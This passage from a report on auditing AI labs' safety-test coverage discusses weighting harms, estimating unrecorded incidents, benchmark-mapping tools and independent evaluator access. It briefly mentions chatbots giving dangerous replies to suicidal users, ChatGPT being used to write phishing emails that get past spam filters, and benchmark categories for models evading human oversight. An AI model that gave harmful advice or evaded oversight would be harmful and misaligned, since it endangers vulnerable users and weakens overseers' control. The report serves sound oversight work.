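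Publishing the points where the order changes lets readers apply their own judgment without redoing the audit. In this example, self-harm overtakes fraud once a self-harm incident counts for more than three frauds, and intrusions overtake self-harm once an intrusion counts for more than four self-harm incidents.

It would be better for a panel to set the weights than for the lab or the auditor to do it alone, because the lab has an interest in the result and the auditor has no special authority on how a suicide attempt compares with a stolen pension. The panel could include fraud victims, bereaved families, clinicians, fraud investigators and security specialists, with lab staff as a minority. It should set the weights before seeing the counts, and the auditor should publish how far the panel's members disagreed.

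The panel would also have to decide whether a weight reflects actual or potential harm. The intrusions of 2026 hurt almost nobody, so a weight of 30 makes sense mainly as a warning about more capable agents. Counting potential harm is reasonable, but the panel should then also count it when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user, even if the user ignores it.

A single weight for each category is crude. It gives the Colorado call the same weight as the Taiwanese romance scam, which had more than 20,000 alleged victims, because each counts as one fraud incident. If the records are good enough, coders should rate each incident individually.

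### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Two overlapping databases can be used to roughly estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one contains 120 fraud incidents, the other 80, and 24 appear in both. The larger database has 24 of the smaller one's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also has 30% of all fraud incidents, the total is 120 / 0.3 = 400. Together the databases contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so an estimated 224 are in neither.

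This method is called capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that applied it to cancer cases missing from a registry and to tuberculosis in Portugal. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes the estimate uncertain, and with an overlap of only 24, the true total could be between roughly 280 and 500.

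The most important assumption is that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. AI incident databases violate this assumption because they depend heavily on the press. If the true total were 800, independent databases of these sizes would share about 12 incidents. But a story in a major newspaper tends to reach both, and if this doubles the overlap to 24, the estimate falls to 400.

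Incidents that no journalist covers may have no chance of entering either database. The 400 would then be, at best, an estimate of the number of frauds that reach the press. If the press covers one fraud in five, the real total is 2,000.

Missed matches, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the auditor misses eight pairs of entries that each describe the same event, the overlap drops from 24 to 16 and the estimate rises to 600. The auditor should therefore check the matching by hand before treating the result as a minimum.

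A source outside the press helps more than a more elaborate formula. Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries in the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams on Americans in 2025. The FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI that year. Older surveys cited by the same researchers suggest that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing 4,400 by 0.048 gives about 92,000 victims. That figure is very rough because some victims wrongly suspect AI and others never realise a scammer used it, but it suggests that the database contains a tiny fraction of the cases.

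Missing incidents can affect the ranking more than the weights do. Suppose the databases in the invented audit record only one in 100 frauds and one in ten self-harm incidents. The actual totals would then be 6,000 frauds and 200 self-harm incidents. With weights of 1 and 10, fraud scores 6,000 and self-harm 2,000, so fraud ranks first again.

### Gaps, reasons and repeat runs

The auditor can now list the harms whose tests are shallow or missing relative to their rank, and the expected harms that have no adequate test. For each gap, the auditor should quote the lab's stated reason and give its publication date, or write "No reason found." The four signs of a principled gap described earlier can help the auditor judge the reason. The lab should have a chance to correct factual errors before publication, but not to rewrite the conclusions.

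Then the auditor should repeat the analysis with other weights, with broader and narrower categories, with and without incidents whose developer is unknown, and with different guesses about missing cases. A gap that appears in nearly every run deserves more attention than one that depends on a single choice. In the invented audit, the intrusion tests are already at the top of the scale, so no set of weights makes them look too shallow. The verdict on fraud depends heavily on how much fraud the databases miss, so better complaint data would be more useful than more debate about weights.

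The results of a coverage audit won't stay current for long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings expire when those assumptions no longer hold. A new model or a serious incident of an unexpected kind would be a good reason to update the list.

### Tools for examining tests

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to map tests onto a list of risks. The team sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to their labels, with agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, so the team used it to label all of the questions. The table shows some of the results.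 One question could count towards several categories.

| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattack | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
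| Automated AI research | 0 |

This is almost the reverse of what frontier labs' system cards contain, mainly because of which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose. They list SecureBio's tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but left them out of the six. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential tests. Their results are good evidence that these public benchmarks can't establish whether a model is safe from catastrophic misuse, but not that labs don't test for it.

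The large numbers also make the coverage look better than it is. *Bench-2-CoP* counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so most of its hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. An auditor could use the same method on system cards, but would have to add incidents, which the paper doesn't include.

Question counts also don't show whether a company reported its results properly. Reuel, Chim and colleagues built a public tool for checking this, described in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the results they examined were reported without at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by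 more than the tool's 5% threshold in just over half of the comparisons. For example, GPT-5's reported scores on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

A coder could use the tool to see what is missing from a published result before scoring its depth. But it covers only language models, so it wouldn't help with voice cloning or image generators. It also offers no way to judge whether a score is good enough for a particular use.

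### Tools for examining incidents

Mengesha and colleagues developed SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe), a format for asking precise questions about incidents. For the Colorado scam, the question might be how many US residents who receive a call from a cloned voice lose money each year. The format requires the auditor to say who is at risk and what counts as exposure.

The researchers then grade the evidence, ranking direct measurements first, estimates that combine partial sources second, and expert judgment third. If the plausible answers differ by a factor of more than 100, they give no estimate. Self-driving cars are an unusually easy case because US companies must report certain crashes. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew faster, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The researchers gave no verdict on wrongful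 arrests caused by facial recognition because nobody knows how many searches state and local police run.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that each question takes one to two hours, so one person could cover all 24 subdomains, with one question each, in about a week. SORT doesn't cover tests, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it won't identify new ways for AI to cause harm, so someone has to know what to ask about.

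*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) starts with a product and looks for past incidents that could recur with it. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt. For an email marketing tool, it suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. For the same tool, a simpler search for similar text suggested an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge.

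The system originally compared products and incidents on eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. After a study with 21 people, the team added 13 more, including how a product failed, which vulnerable groups it affected and what safeguards existed. These would also be useful columns in a coverage audit. GPT-4o rated the original system's suggestions above those of the text search in 86% of comparisons. But GPT-4o had also produced the labels used to train the system, so the two may miss the same things.

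A lab or an auditor could use RiskLens to choose incidents to turn into tests. RiskLens can't show whether a developer has already tested for them, and it can only suggest incidents that someone has recorded.

### Who could do the audit, and with what access

University researchers, journalists or a consumer group could do the public part of the audit. But they can't see a lab's unpublished tests or user complaints, which might show that a harm with few public incidents is common.

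Brundage and colleagues propose much deeper audits, in which independent experts could examine training processes, model internals and governance records, and interview staff. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", which include addiction to AI and help with self-harm. That is broader than most safety frameworks, but a coverage audit would still need finer categories.

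Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more private information and see more of the company. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet provide that level of assurance. A coverage audit probably doesn't need it, because for most gaps the second level should be enough to find out whether a test exists, when the lab ran it and who decided not to publish it.

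Some outsiders already have access of this kind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

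These evaluators could answer many questions that a public audit leaves open, but only if their agreements allow it. An evaluator whose scope is alignment may never ask about fraud. Most of these organisations also specialise in the harms that labs already test for in depth, so they would need help from fraud investigators and clinicians.

A sensible approach would be for outsiders to code the public record and publish the gaps, and for an evaluator embedded in the lab to investigate them. For each gap, the evaluator would report whether a test exists, how thorough it is and whether the lab had recorded a reason for the omission. The public would learn more about coverage without seeing the test questions.

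Auditors' financial interests could compromise an audit's result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. They also call for exploring other ways to pay for audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

### How an audit could fail

A company could respond to a published list of gaps by adding a quick test for every item. If it described each test fully, it would score well on depth even if none of the tests could detect the harm. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as evidence of safety. The best protection is to try the tests on known cases. An auditor could take the conversations from a real incident, remove identifying details and check whether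 the lab's grader would mark the chatbot's replies as failures.

The choice of categories can also determine an audit's result before any questions are counted. Prandi and colleagues grouped their results under the EU code's four main risks and reported that 88.2% of the questions were relevant to harmful manipulation. Nearly all of those questions test for hallucination or bias. Only 642, or 0.3% of the collection, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. A reader who saw only the 88.2% would think manipulation was the best-tested of the four risks.

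More testing won't reveal a harm that nobody put on the list. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, calls this the "threat-model coverage gap". Automated attackers may search a fixed set of harms more thoroughly and cheaply than people, but they stay within that set. Gaikwad found that prompts in languages other than English exposed harms that English benchmarks missed in a current open-weight model, and argues for evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. This gives auditors a practical reason to recruit coders who read other languages and to let people outside the lab add to the list of expected harms.

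Labs will withhold some results for security reasons, often rightly. Publishing the questions from a biological weapons test could help an attacker or let future models train on the answers. If coders record a withheld test as "none", they penalize the lab for being careful, but if they accept every claim of secrecy, the lab can hide any gap. They should use a separate code, "withheld", until someone with access confirms that the test exists and checks how thorough it is. The lab should also explain what danger publication would create, which is easy for instructions on evading DNA screening but much harder for the share of suicidal users who received a bad answer.
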